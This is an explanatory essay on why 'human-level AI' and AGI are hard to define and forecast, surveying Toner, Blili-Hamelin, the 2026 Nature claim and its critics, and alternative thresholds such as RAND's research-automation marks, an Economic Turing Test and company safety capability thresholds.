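Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, notes that people define AGI differently. Because AI's abilities are uneven, systems may meet some definitions many years before others. These differences wouldn't have mattered much if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person, because a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time.

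Toner describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The term was useful while AI was far from all of them, but today's systems satisfy some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away. A commenter on Toner's post blames the disagreement on people with an interest in blurring a term that used to have a fairly standard meaning. That may explain some of the claims, but the older definitions also differed. Pennachin and Goertzel's, which Toner lists, requires a program with its own "worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and dispositions".

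Toner concludes that people should stop using the word. Grace and Muehlhauser (2015) both made versions of a stronger claim, that AI skips human level. Suppose a system's abilities on four tasks are 64, 16, 4 and 1/4 times the human level, and each doubles every year. After two years, they are 256, 64, 16 and 1 times the human level. The system is then at least human-level at every task without ever having been about human-level.

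A forecaster who wants to know when AI could replace people needs only the first of these. It has a definite date in the example, because the system still catches up on the fourth task after getting far ahead on the other three. But the example has no period in which AI is roughly as capable as people. The claim that AI skips human level therefore matters more to someone who expects such a period, perhaps as a chance to test safety measures before AI becomes much stronger.

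The claim would fail if weak abilities caught up quickly enough. For example, if the weakest ability had started at a quarter of the human level and grown tenfold a year while the others stayed at twice the human level, the system would have been close to human level at everything within eight months. The claim therefore depends on whether the gap between a system's best and worst abilities shrinks from one generation to the next. The AGI Score can't show this because it gives no credit for performance above the human level.

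AI performance can also be uneven within a single skill. The Yale Review describes a school maths problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, making 190 in total. Researchers at Apple added that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. This doesn't change the answer, but additions of this kind made several models do much worse. A person who can solve the original problem can usually ignore the extra detail. A model might therefore match people on the standard wording and fall below them on another, so even the claim that a model is human-level at school maths needs to be tested on a range of wordings. Apple's tests are from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be less easily distracted.

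### Whether "human-level" is too contested to have an answer

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that people define AGI differently partly because they want different things from AI. They compare intelligence to health and well-being, which also involve judgements about what is desirable. On this view, people can't settle on one definition of AGI without agreeing on social and ethical priorities. *Unsocial Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), classifies definitions by their assumptions about these priorities and calls for democratic ways of deciding what kinds of machine intelligence to pursue.

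A contested question can still have a factual answer, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't say otherwise. *The Relativity of AGI* comes closer to saying there is no fact, because it calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison" that can't define AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives an example from 2023, when a research team claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Other researchers largely agreed about what the model could do but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, which more tests of the same model couldn't have settled.

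To conclude that there is no fact about whether a system is human-level, we would also have to assume that no definition is better than its rivals. Even then, some cases would be clear. People disagree about where to draw the poverty line, but a family that can't afford food is poor wherever they draw it. Similarly, a pocket calculator isn't human-level by any serious definition, and a system that could learn and do everything better and more cheaply than any person would qualify under almost all of them.

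A forecaster can therefore give a range of dates, from when AI first satisfies any reasonable definition to when it satisfies them all. That range may be too wide to be very useful. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecasts for "every task" and "every occupation" were 69 years apart. But a forecaster who specifies the people, tasks and cost has asked a factual question, even if personal values influenced those choices.

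Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the proposal that researchers should define AGI better. They agree that better definitions could help, but object that AGI appeals to people as a single goal for the whole field, when researchers should pursue many goals. They also expect the hype around the word to continue however carefully it is defined. These are good reasons to give up AGI as a research goal, but they don't show that the question of whether a system has reached a well-specified threshold has no answer.

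The indeterminacy claim would look weaker if one definition predicted far more than the others, but no one has found such a definition yet. For example, if systems that met a definition could also learn new jobs, run businesses and do original research, while systems that fell just short could do none of these, people with very different values would have a reason to use that definition.

### The claim that AI is already human-level

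In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their starting definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but say we can recognize clear cases without one. They also want to judge machines as we judge other people, by what they say and the problems they solve.

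Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes three tiers of evidence:

1. The *Turing-test* tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. The *expert* tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
3. The *superhuman* tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that leading LLMs meet the first two. They don't require the third, because few people meet it. They also say that general intelligence doesn't require a body, and give the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. They don't think it matters that LLMs need far more data than children, because someone who masters chess in ten years can play as well as someone who masters it in one.

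The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out a tension in this argument. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks people can do, but they call that standard biased towards humans when critics mention tasks that need a body. They could answer that motor skills aren't cognitive, but then their argument would depend heavily on which skills they count as cognitive.

Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objects that a large enough table of stored answers could imitate intelligent conversation without being intelligent. He thinks we are right to infer more from a person's answers than from a machine's, because we know the person has a human brain. This objection is strong if the question is whether LLMs really think. It matters less for a capability metric, where a system's inner workings are important only if they make it fail in situations the test left out.

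In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without giving them this competence. In one experiment they describe, people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources and often gave the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to stay confident. A score based only on the verdicts would have missed this difference.

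Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. That is a forecast rather than an observation, and Epoch AI objects that it treats future AI as little more than an improved version of existing LLMs.

Both sides could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about AGI. They dispute partly what the term should require, but part of the disagreement is testable, since researchers can check whether a model's performance holds up when conditions change. If Chen and colleagues are right, LLMs can reach human level. But they name no score at which a system became human-level, so they don't give forecasters a threshold.

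### Effects that come before or after human level

Even a precisely defined human level might be the wrong thing to forecast. People who ask when AI will be human-level often want to know when it will cause something else, such as mass unemployment or much faster research. An AI that can't look after a toddler might still be able to design better AI systems or break into computer networks, so those effects could come long before human level. Other effects could come later, such as Toner's example of AI that no longer needs people for energy, chips or anything else. Such an AI would need control of mines, factories and power stations, and being as clever as a person wouldn't be enough to get it.

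Goldfeder and colleagues reject human performance even as a natural reference point. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that people in general are bad at chess and only seem good compared with each other. They report that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis replied that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these to learn more than a tiny share of possible tasks.

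*Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* is a proposed alternative goal that would be measured by how fast a system learns new skills. But by definition, the system must be able to learn to outperform people at *any* task people can do, so the goal still requires a human level of performance for every task. The definition also includes useful tasks that people can't do, but doesn't define "useful".

### Thresholds for particular effects

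Toner recommends naming the milestone that would trigger the effect. Fully automated AI research could lead to very rapid progress, for instance, and AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses. Other substitutes for human level are more specific:

- *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organization RAND, suggests that governments should reconsider plans based on long timelines if AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.
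- Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an "Economic Turing Test", which *Pathways to AGI* describes. An AI passes for a job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay.
- AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for particular dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them.

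None of these requires AI to match people at everything. But each needs a measurement that corresponds to an effect in the world, and it can be hard to show that it does.

Take the share of AI research that AI does. If AI does a share *f* of the work instantly and the rest takes people as long as before, research speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f*)

The speedup is 2 times when AI does half the work, 10 times when it does 90% and 100 times when it does 99%. Most of the acceleration therefore comes well after RAND's 50% mark, though waiting for experiments could reduce it. RAND uses 50% only as a signal to reconsider plans, so a round number may be good enough. Someone would still have to decide whether to count tasks, hours or something else, and what "substantially" means.

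Measuring dangerous capabilities poses a similar problem. A written exam can measure what a model knows about viruses, but the worry is that the model will help someone make a dangerous virus who couldn't have made one without it. To estimate this risk, researchers could give some novices the model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do at a harmless laboratory task. The result would depend on who took part and how long they had, and a new model might need a new trial.

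These safety thresholds still have an advantage over human level. An experiment can test whether a system helps novices in a laboratory, but people can agree on everything a system does and still dispute whether it is human-level. A safety threshold also doesn't have to be exact. A company can set it low enough that any model below it is very unlikely to be dangerous, and accept some false alarms. A forecaster can't do the same, because a threshold that is too low makes the predicted date too early.

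Another option is to measure AI's effects directly. RAND recommends that AI companies track how much AI speeds up their own research, and METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic tried to estimate this. This approach avoids having to infer the effect from a test score, but it can't give any warning before the effect begins. Toner also suggests describing vivid outcomes, such as a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Such an outcome would be obvious without a benchmark, but by then it would be far too late to prepare.
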